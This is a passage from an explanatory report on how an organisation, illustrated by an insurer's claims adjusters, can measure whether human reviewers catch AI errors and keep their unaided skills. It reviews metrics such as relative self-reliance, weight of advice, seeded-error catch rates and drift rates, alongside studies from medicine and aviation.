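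The four counts also give the sampling error of the ratio itself:

standard error of ln(ratio) = √[(claims that only one side got right) ÷ (440 × 470)]

For Team A, only one side was right on 54 + 24 = 78 claims. The ratio has a standard error of about 0.019 and a 95% interval from 0.90 to 0.97. If next year's test gave a ratio of 0.91, the change might be due to chance.

Published results confirm that the ratio of human to AI accuracy is a poor guide to whether people would make a good backstop for the AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people scored 62.5% and the model 65.3%, a ratio of 0.96, and people were right on roughly 37% of the model's errors. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares the majority vote of 48 experts with a pair of fine-tuned language models on 89 management pitches. Both were right on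 24 pitches, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. The experts were therefore 42% accurate and the models 63%, a ratio of 0.66. Yet the experts were right on 13 of the models' 33 errors, or 39%, which is slightly more than in the first paper despite the lower ratio.

A second AI may be no better than a person at checking a model's work. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and a model, and 0.60 for two models from different companies. A company also can't easily instruct a model to make different mistakes from its staff. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that human and AI errors in forecasting were positively correlated, and that prompts asking the model to correct for human errors or argue the contrary view didn't reliably change this.

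The overlap between human and AI errors can vary greatly within a single task. In one dataset in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people and AI hardly ever failed on the same items. The items that only the AI got right all involved technical threats, such as suspicious links disguised as educational resources, and the researchers suggest leaving social manipulation to people. The insurer should break its four counts down by type of claim, because adjusters might catch most of the AI's errors on disputed injuries but almost none on forged invoices.

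### Deciding which answers were right

The insurer shouldn't use the settlement on file as the ground truth for a closed claim, even though it is the easiest option. The AI decided or recommended the outcome of nine claims in ten, so the insurer would mostly be checking the AI against its own answers.

Having people review those answers first would not solve the problem. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked online workers to label themes in 200 quotations from community conversations about health. They scored GPT-4's labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses real cases or reports false ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Experienced adjusters may be less suggestible than online workers on a subjective task, but the insurer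 can avoid the risk by not showing the AI's output to the panel.

Later events can also provide ground truth, but they are visible for only some decisions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives the example of a lender, who can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. The insurer hears about wrongful refusals mainly when customers appeal, and it may never learn that a claim it paid was fraudulent. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses the further complication that the person who made the decision may have known things that were never recorded.

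Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a partial way round it in a trial at a Wisconsin court. A judge decided whether to release arrested people without cash bail, and saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of cases. The judge could err by releasing somebody who went on to offend or by demanding bail from somebody who wouldn't have. Nobody can observe the second kind of error, but simple accounting gives the total, with each term as a share of cases:

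errors = 2 × (released and offended) + (bail demanded) − (would offend if released)

Only the last term is unknown. Cases were randomly assigned to come with a recommendation or not, so that term should be about the same in both groups, and it cancels when researchers subtract one group's total from the other's. The recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The method gives only a range for the algorithm working alone, but the algorithm was clearly less accurate than the judge on two of the study's three outcomes, failure to appear and violent crime.

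The insurer's panel avoids part of the problem by examining both refused and paid claims. However, *Position* (2026), a paper on how people construct ground truth, points out that experts disagree with one another and that the same radiologist may read the same image differently on another day. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on chest X-rays in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, using the majority view of five radiologists as the reference. Three other radiologists agreed with it about 95% of the time when the five were nearly unanimous, but only 63% when they had split three to two.

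Contested cases can hide differences between people and AI. The radiologists scored more than 22 F1 points higher than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 at spotting medical support devices in the X-rays when the panel agreed, but slightly lower when it had split. If the insurer's sample contained many contested claims, its ratio would move towards 1 regardless of the adjusters' skill. The insurer should therefore have several experts judge each claim independently, and report results for agreed and contested claims side by side.

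Changing the reference can even reverse the result. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. The students scored 60.4% unaided and the AI scored 70.0% when measured against the labels in a public repository, a ratio of 0.86. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images and judged 23 of them indeterminate. The students scored 78.4% on the remaining 27 and the AI scored 77.8%, a ratio of 1.01. Dropping the hard images accounts for some of the change, and the panel members often disagreed, so the second ratio may not be the true one. Arthritis was present in 21 of the 27 images, so answering "yes" every time would also have scored 77.8%.

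Rare events make this last difficulty worse. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard medical example of a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of women have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Suppose 1% of the insurer's claims are fraudulent and its AI detects fraud at the same rates. The AI would be right on 89.9% of claims, whereas a system that never flagged a claim would be right on 99%. A random sample of 500 claims would contain only about five frauds. The insurer needs a separate test for fraud, with extra known cases, that counts how many frauds the people and the AI each caught and how many honest customers each accused. Even then, the known cases would include only frauds that somebody had already caught.

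### Formulas that include the pair

So far the test has compared people with the AI. Di Santi and Florida's *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, the source of the Dependency Ratio, adds the score that people and AI reach together. Suppose the insurer's adjusters score 88 alone, the AI scores 94, and adjusters working with the AI score 95. The three formulas then give:

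- Dependency Ratio = AI ÷ pair = 94 ÷ 95 = 0.99
- Human Reliance Index = 1 − Dependency Ratio = 0.01
- Cognitive Amplification Index = (pair − better of the two alone) ÷ better of the two alone = (95 − 94) ÷ 94 = 0.01

The Dependency Ratio mostly reflects how good the AI is. The adjusters' ratio of 0.99 counts as "AI-dominated", although they score 88 alone. Any team using this AI would get the same label, because the band begins at 0.8 and the ratio can't fall below 0.94 when the highest possible score with the AI is 100. Even experts who scored 99 both alone and with the AI would have a ratio of 0.95.

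The name of the Human Reliance Index is also confusing, because a high value means that people add a lot to the AI's score, not that they rely on the AI.

The evidence for these formulas comes from a computer simulation in which Di Santi and Florida programmed 1,000 artificial agents whose skills grew when they worked alone and could decay when they used AI. In one set of runs, agents that delegated everything had a Dependency Ratio of 1.00, while those that used AI least had a ratio of 1.48 because their work fell well short of the AI's. A reader who took a higher ratio to mean more dependence would wrongly conclude that the second group depended more on AI. Di Santi and Florida do describe their bands as rough guides and say that values above 1 mean the pair has underperformed the AI. They also say the measures should be read together with a fourth, which tracks unaided performance over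 time.

The Cognitive Amplification Index is more useful because it measures whether a human and an AI working together outperform the better of the two alone. In the simulation, it became positive only after Di Santi and Florida added a term that let human skill raise the joint score. Only experiments with people can show whether human skill has this effect in practice.

### Whether pairs beat the better of the two

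On average, people working with AI do worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. A 2024 analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a shortfall of 0.23 on the same comparison. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the new analysis, with small human audits, and the results varied widely between experiments. However, the two analyses reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

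The benefit of working together seems to depend on whether people or the AI are better to begin with. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 analysis, working together helped more where people started out ahead of the AI, and human involvement often reduced performance where the AI was already better. The insurer's AI is already better than its people. If its pairs scored 95 against the AI's 94, they would be doing better than most, although on 500 claims the difference is only five decisions and could easily be chance.

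*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is one exception. People answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone, yet people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o by itself. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve. Experimental design may explain some of the poor results elsewhere. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the studies from the 2024 analysis and finds tentative evidence of better results where participants learned how their decisions had turned out, which most of the studies didn't tell them.

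Keeping human and AI judgements separate may work better than giving people the AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer before deciding, with one in which a person and the AI judge independently and a second person decides when they disagree. Across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, the independent method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate. It did less well when the AI was wrong. In those cases the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, because people working alone tended to make the same mistakes as the AI.

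The method also costs more, because 22% to 49% of cases in those datasets needed a second person. If the insurer used it for the 2,000 claims a month on which the AI now makes recommendations, and a third led to disagreement, it would need about 670 extra judgements a month. But all 2,000 claims would have an adjuster's unaided answer, so the insurer would get a new blind paired sample each month and would only need to pay a panel to establish the ground truth.

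## Testing whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

The insurer's adjusters decide 2,000 claims a month after seeing the AI's recommendation on each. Their signatures show that a person had the chance to reject each recommendation, but not that anyone read the file or would have noticed a mistake. To find out how much protection this review gives customers, the insurer has to compare what adjusters do when the AI is right with what they do when it is wrong.

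### The limits of an override rate

The override rate is the share of recommendations that adjusters reject. If the AI is right on 94% of the 2,000 claims, as it was in the blind paired test, 120 of its recommendations are wrong. Adjusters who rejected exactly those 120 would have an override rate of 6%. Adjusters who rejected 120 recommendations at random would have the same rate, but they would catch only about 7 mistakes and reject about 113 correct recommendations.

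A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 6% to 3%, the AI may have improved or the adjusters may have stopped checking. Tracking overrides over time, as Boudreaux suggests, is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how often the AI is wrong.

### Cases where the adjuster and the AI disagree

The agreement fraction is simply 1 minus the override rate, so it has the same weakness. The switch fraction is more specific, because it covers only cases of initial disagreement, but it doesn't take account of who was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split it into two measures that do:

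relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person stood firm ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose the insurer collects 200 yes-or-no cases, such as whether a policy covers a loss, in which the adjuster and the AI first disagree.

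| Who was right at first | Cases | Adjuster switched | Adjuster stood firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 140 | 126 | 14 |
| The adjuster | 60 | 42 | 18 |

Relative AI reliance is 126 ÷ 140 = 0.90, and relative self-reliance is 18 ÷ 60 = 0.30. The adjusters end up right in 126 + 18 = 144 cases, or 72%, compared with 70% if they had always followed the AI. They corrected 18 of the AI's mistakes but also rejected 14 correct recommendations, a net gain of four cases in 200, which is small enough to be due to chance.

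The two measures also show whether adjusters can tell good advice from bad. These adjusters switched in 168 of the 200 cases, or 84%. If they had switched at that rate whether the AI or the adjuster was right, relative AI reliance would have been 0.84 and relative self-reliance 0.16. The two measures always add up to 1 when switching is unrelated to who is right. The adjusters' figures add up to 1.20, so they showed some judgement, but not much.

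The same sum leads to a different reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people recruited online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then showed them an AI's answer and let them change their own. They chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half. Relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance 0.72, and Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the sum is only 1.02, because people kept their first answer about 70% of the time when the AI was right and 72% when it was wrong. This looks more like a habit of not switching than an ability to recognise wrong advice.

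When the software also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, the figures were 0.39 and 0.69, and their sum rose somewhat to 1.08. Other kinds of explanation have worked less well. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, so a company that published only its relative AI reliance could present this as a success. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that may be due to chance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude that such aids have rarely brought the benefits that researchers expected.

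Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. This is sensible for measuring reliance, but it removes the mistakes that people and the AI share. Team B in the blind paired test was right on only 3 of the 30 cases the AI got wrong. If its adjusters kept their own answers on those three, their relative self-reliance would be the maximum of 1.0, even though the other 27 errors went through.

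Using only disagreements also means the test needs many claims. Team A disagreed with the AI on about 78 claims in 500, so at that rate the insurer would need some 1,300 claims to find 200 disagreements. *Why not both?* (2023) reports that limiting its analysis to disagreements removed much of the statistical power, and that it could not detect significant differences. Even with 200 disagreements, the insurer's figure for relative self-reliance is based on 60 cases and has a 95% interval of about 0.20 to 0.43.

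The insurer should not expect both measures to reach 1. If the AI's errors follow no pattern that people can recognise, adjusters do best by always following either the AI or their own judgement, whichever is more accurate overall. If there is a pattern, the insurer can work out what a good reviewer might achieve. Suppose 50 of the 200 disagreements concern disputed injuries, and the adjuster is right in 40 of them. Following the adjuster on injuries and the AI on everything else would give 170 correct decisions, or 85%, so 72% looks poor by comparison. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends a benchmark of this kind, based on the best use of both answers.

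### Advice about amounts

Many recommendations are numbers, and an adjuster can move part of the way towards a number. The usual measure for this is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an adjuster thinks a flooded family needs 20 nights in a hotel, the AI recommends 30, and the adjuster approves 25. The adjuster has moved 5 of the 10 nights towards the AI's figure, so the weight of advice is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. It would be 0 if the adjuster had stayed at 20, and 1 if they had approved 30. If the adjuster and the AI start with the same number, the measure is undefined because the formula divides by zero. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, people go beyond the advice in about 6% of cases, and researchers commonly score these cases as 1.

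*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that studies of advice typically find an average of about 0.3, so people tend to favour their own judgement. It also notes that an average can hide a mixture of strategies. One adjuster might move halfway to the AI's figure on every claim, while another adopts it on half of the claims and ignores it on the rest. Both average 0.5, but the second adjuster may be picking out the AI's mistakes. The insurer should therefore look at the spread of values as well as the average, and calculate both separately for good and bad advice.

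These formulas are worth checking against the original papers before copying them, because two formulas in the appendix of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis, appear to be misprints. The fraction for relative self-reliance has the same top and bottom, so it would always equal 1. The fraction for weight of advice is upside down, so it would give a value of 2 in the hotel example.

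### Answering first or seeing the advice at once

All the measures that involve switching need the adjuster's initial decision. In an answer-first test, the adjuster records a decision, sees the AI's recommendation and then confirms or changes the decision. This shows how the recommendation affected each decision. However, adjusters who must decide first have to look at the file, so they may catch more mistakes in the test than in their normal work. They may also defend an answer simply because they have written it down.

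If adjusters see the recommendation from the start, the test is closer to the insurer's normal work. It can show how often they accept wrong recommendations, but not which adjusters would have made the same mistake alone. To estimate the average effect of the advice, the insurer can randomly assign some adjusters to judge the same claims without the AI, then compare the two groups' accuracy.

### Shaw and Nave's experiments

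Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used this comparison between groups in the first of three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Across all three, they analysed 9,593 answers from 1,372 people. The participants worked on seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. The researchers inserted these wrong answers, called seeded errors, to see who would notice them.

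In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 had the chatbot. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for those without AI, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 79.8% overstates how often the AI misled people, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of by themselves, and more than half of the answers from people without AI were incorrect. The fall in accuracy is a better guide, from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% when it was available but wrong. The 31.5% includes people who never opened the chat, so the fall is the average effect of having the chatbot available.

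The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 74.6% of the time without a time limit and 72.3% with one. Time pressure made no clear difference to how well they told right answers from wrong ones, but it did affect whether they solved the problem after rejecting a wrong answer. Across all three experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot rejected its answer and solved the problem in 19.7% of cases. Under time pressure, they did so in only 6.2%, and in another 13.8% they rejected the AI's answer but still got the problem wrong. An insurer that counted every override of a bad recommendation as a catch would include cases where the reviewer's own decision was also wrong.

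In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave offered one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately after each answer whether it was right. The table compares this group with the others.

| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong | Wrong AI answers overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
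| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Third, with both | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the override rate for wrong answers, and people also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Even so, they were far less accurate with a faulty chatbot than without one. The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback had the larger effect, because everyone in the group got both. Feedback would be easier for the insurer to try, since it could tell adjusters soon afterwards which mistakes they had missed.

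Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer uncritically. Their experiments are strong evidence that people do this when solving puzzles, but Shaw and Nave note that they tested one kind of reasoning, in one sitting, under controlled conditions. Their chatbot was also wrong about half the time. An adjuster whose AI is wrong on 6% of claims has much less reason to check each one, and may check less than their participants did.

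### From the laboratory to the claims department

Most other research on this subject is at least as far from an insurer's work. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and found 22 that met their criteria. In 20 of these, the participants were novices, mostly online workers. Seven studies simulated the AI instead of using a real one. The tasks included identifying birds and leaves, solving mazes and spotting fake hotel reviews. In most of the studies, people answered first, and few studies tracked how reliance changed as people got used to a system.

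The studies also define over-reliance differently. Ten use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, in which a person who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied on it, even if that was the person's own answer from the start. Ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude such cases. Two use a third scheme with eight categories. Even for cases of disagreement, the percentage depends on the denominator. The insurer's adjusters gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 42 cases. That is 70% of the 60 cases in which it could have happened, but 21% of all 200 disagreements, the denominator in the review's formula for over-reliance.

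A company can therefore use the methods from this research, but not the results. Experienced adjusters know far more about claims than online workers know about hotel reviews, which should help them spot mistakes. But they also have hundreds of files to review and have seen the AI be right for years, which could make them check less carefully. These studies don't show which influence is stronger, so the relative self-reliance of 0.72 among online workers isn't a standard for judging the insurer's 0.30.

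The formulas also need some adapting, because they work best when an answer is simply right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that text from a language model can be partly correct. An AI might rightly recommend refusing a claim but cite an exclusion that isn't in the policy. An adjuster who already expected a refusal might never check the reason. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research which found that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people examine its reasoning less. The insurer should score the outcome, the amount and the stated reason separately.

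### Seeded errors in live work

To find out what adjusters do on an ordinary working day, the insurer can put seeded errors among their real claims. The best errors to use are ones the AI has actually made, such as the 30 from the blind paired test, because invented ones may be too obvious. Staff adapt these to current claims whose correct settlement a panel has already worked out. The adjusters know the company does this, but not when or on which claims.

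Suppose the insurer seeds 40 of the month's 2,000 recommendations with errors and the adjusters correct 26 of them. The catch rate is 65%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 78%. The insurer also has to count how often adjusters reject correct recommendations, since an adjuster who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

The organisation can then use the catch rate to estimate how many real mistakes got through. Suppose the adjusters also corrected 78 genuine errors that month, all confirmed by a panel. If they catch genuine errors at the same 65% rate, there were about 78 ÷ 0.65 = 120 in total, and 42 reached customers. If genuine errors are harder to spot than the seeded ones, more than 42 got through.

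A low catch rate has two possible causes, which need different remedies. The adjusters may not know enough to recognise the mistake, or they may know enough but follow the AI anyway. Without seeing the AI's answers, Team A was right on 24 (80%) of its 30 cases where the AI was wrong. If the team caught only 65% of similar errors in live work, the 15-point gap would suggest that seeing the recommendation, or the pressure of the working day, was making its adjusters less careful. Team B was right on only 10% of its cases without the AI's answers, so telling its adjusters to be more careful would achieve little.

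Seeded errors could reach customers. In the example, adjusters missed 14, and any one might have led to a wrongful refusal or a payment that the insurer could not easily recover. The claims software therefore has to hold back every letter and payment on a seeded claim until a second person, who knows about the seed, has corrected the decision. This delays the claim, so the insurer should leave out urgent ones, such as those from families with nowhere to sleep. It must also remove the false recommendation from the file afterwards. Otherwise another employee might act on it months later, or the company might train its next AI on it.

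A safer alternative is to disguise closed claims as new ones and add them to the queue. No customer is waiting for these decisions, but adjusters may recognise an old case or try to phone the claimant. The insurer could use both methods, with closed claims for testing wrongful refusals, which would harm customers most, and live claims for testing small overpayments. Somebody outside the claims department should choose the planted errors, because a manager whose results depend on them might pick easy ones.

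### Review time

Review time is easier to measure, because the claims software can record how long an adjuster has a file open before signing. Very short times are the most informative. An adjuster who approves the refusal of a claim after 40 seconds cannot have read its 80-page file. A long time proves much less, since the adjuster may have been reading carefully or doing something else while the file was open.

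The insurer can learn more by comparing how long adjusters spend on seeded and ordinary claims. If they spend about four minutes on a claim whether the recommendation is right or wrong, they may not be noticing the errors. If they spend nine minutes on the seeded claims but still approve them, they probably noticed a problem and couldn't resolve it, so training or access to a senior colleague might help.

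Setting a minimum review time may not be enough to make adjusters check more, because most of Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers even when they had no time limit. At ten minutes each, the 2,000 claims would also take 333 hours of adjusters' time a month. Some adjusters would just leave files open until the minimum time had passed, and customers would wait longer for their money.

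## Testing whether staff can still do the work unaided

Adjusters who miss the AI's mistakes may have lost the ability to settle claims themselves, or may never have had it. An AI-off test checks whether they have it by giving them claims to settle with the AI switched off. The blind paired test already includes an AI-off test, because its adjusters worked without the AI. They got 88% of claims right, but one score doesn't show whether they would have got 95% or 80% before the insurer adopted AI.

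### Running an AI-off test

To measure a change, the insurer needs a baseline, ideally from before it introduced the AI. If it never took one, it can treat the 88% as a late baseline and measure only change from then on. It can also compare its adjusters with those at a branch that still works by hand, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

The insurer can do better if it is about to introduce AI for another kind of claim. It tests everyone first, then randomly chooses which teams get the AI now and which get it a year later. Suppose that after a year, unaided scores have fallen from 88% to 85% in the teams with the AI and from 88% to 87% in the teams still waiting. Something other than the AI probably lowered both groups' scores by a point, so the best estimate is that the AI lowered scores by two points.

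Each test needs new claims that are as hard as the last ones. Reusing familiar claims would test memory. The insurer can prepare two sets, matched by type and size of claim, and have a panel work out the answers to both. Half of the adjusters take set A first and set B later, and the other half do the reverse, so any difference in difficulty cancels out. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, people did no worse after losing their AI assistant. But the follow-up questions were about the task they had just finished, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle a new one.

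During the test, adjusters should work without the AI but keep everything else, including the policy documents and the telephone. The insurer should record their accuracy, how long they take and how many claims they leave unfinished. It should retest some of them after two weeks of unaided work. An adjuster whose accuracy rises from 80% back to 88% in that time was only rusty, whereas one who stays at 80% needs retraining.

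Staff's results with the AI can't replace this test. In Wu, Belem and Fu's *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse afterwards, and predictions based on their scores with the AI were too high. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a correlation of about −0.31 between assisted and unassisted performance among 97 people playing a board game. The insurer's staff who perform best with the AI could therefore be among the weakest when they work unaided.

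### The Human Cognitive Drift Rate

Di Santi and Florida, who proposed the Dependency Ratio, also suggest a measure of how unaided performance changes over time. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, they call it the Human Cognitive Drift Rate:

drift rate = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between the tests

If the insurer's adjusters score 88% now and 85% in two years, the drift rate is −3 ÷ 2 = −1.5 points a year. Di Santi and Florida interpret a negative rate as deterioration and a rate of zero or more as preserved or improved skill. They recommend that organisations improve the joint performance of people and AI only while the rate stays at or above zero. So far they have tried the measure only in their computer simulation.

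A cut-off at exactly zero would cause many false alarms, because chance alone would make the rate negative about half the time even if the adjusters' skill didn't change. With 500 claims in each test, the 95% interval for the insurer's rate runs from about −3.6 to +0.6 points a year. The insurer would need roughly 2,000 claims in each test for an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point fall, and more if some adjusters are much better than others.

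Even a fall in the score too large to be chance might not mean that anyone has lost skill. Suppose the adjusters are right on 92% of simple claims and 72% of disputed ones. If 20% of the claims in the first test are disputed, they score 88%. If 35% are disputed in the second test, they score 85% with the same skill. The share of disputed claims is likely to rise like this if the insurer draws its test claims from the adjusters' own work, because the AI tends to take over the simple claims first. To correct for the change, the insurer can calculate a separate score for each type of claim and weight the scores in both tests by the first test's mix.

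Staff turnover can produce the same fall:

| Adjusters | First test | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 experienced, who then left | 90% | – |
| 10 experienced, who stayed | 90% | 90% |
| 10 junior, who stayed | 84% | 84% |
| 10 newcomers | – | 81% |
| Average | 88% | 85% |

Nobody in this table got worse. Turnover can also hide a loss of skill. If the ten junior adjusters had left without being replaced and the twenty experienced ones had fallen from 90% to 89%, the average would have risen from 88% to 89%. The insurer should therefore calculate the drift rate only for people who took both tests, and report leavers and newcomers separately.

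Practice effects raise scores because adjusters who have taken the test before know its format and how to divide their time. A two-point gain from familiarity could therefore hide a two-point loss of skill. The insurer can estimate this gain by giving the same tests to a comparison group that doesn't use the AI at work. Frequent testing also gives adjusters unaided practice, which may preserve the skill the insurer is trying to measure. The insurer can avoid this by testing a different random sample of adjusters each time, but it can then no longer follow individuals.

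### Experienced endoscopists

The colonoscopy study cited at the start is the best-known evidence that experienced professionals can lose skill after using AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

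Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. Two tests a few months apart are a poor basis for an annual drift rate. Six points in about three months would become −24 points a year, which would bring detection close to zero within another year, and nobody expects a fall that large.

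The main objection is that the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of unaided cases, so the researchers could not fully adjust for the change. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which might partly have been a return to normal after a few unusually good months.

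One of the study's results adds to the doubt. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without AI in the first. If the AI helped and the patients were similar, the figure should have gone up. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had become less effective even with the AI on.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two secondary measures that did not fall significantly. The argument is fair for advanced adenomas, whose number per examination hardly changed. It is weaker for adenomas of all kinds, whose average number fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

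The closest study to a replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Three of them improved and three got worse. The 95% interval is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the study makes a large loss unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

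The timing of the tests may also explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. For the insurer, that would mean performance dips in the first weeks after a withdrawal and then recovers, so a second test after two weeks is worthwhile.

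Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study "a reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years for many other reasons, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

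### What pilots forgot

Airlines faced this problem decades earlier, when autopilots took over most of the flying. Replying to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, the Polish researchers cite aviation as a field where too much automation has weakened manual skills. Their source is *Flying the Needles*, in which Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did.

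Some skills last longer than others. Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

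An AI-off test should therefore score each part of the job separately. An adjuster might still calculate a payment correctly but no longer notice that an invoice is missing. Other skills may improve. Van de Sande and colleagues describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors who leave some of the search for growths to AI pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel and deciding what to do about a growth. They recommend auditing performance both with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it off.

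### Newcomers who never learned

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose a skill they had, from never-skilling, in which beginners don't learn a skill because AI does the work that would have taught them. It also describes mis-skilling, in which people learn the AI's mistakes. The insurer could look for mis-skilling by checking whether newcomers working unaided make the AI's errors more often than veterans do.

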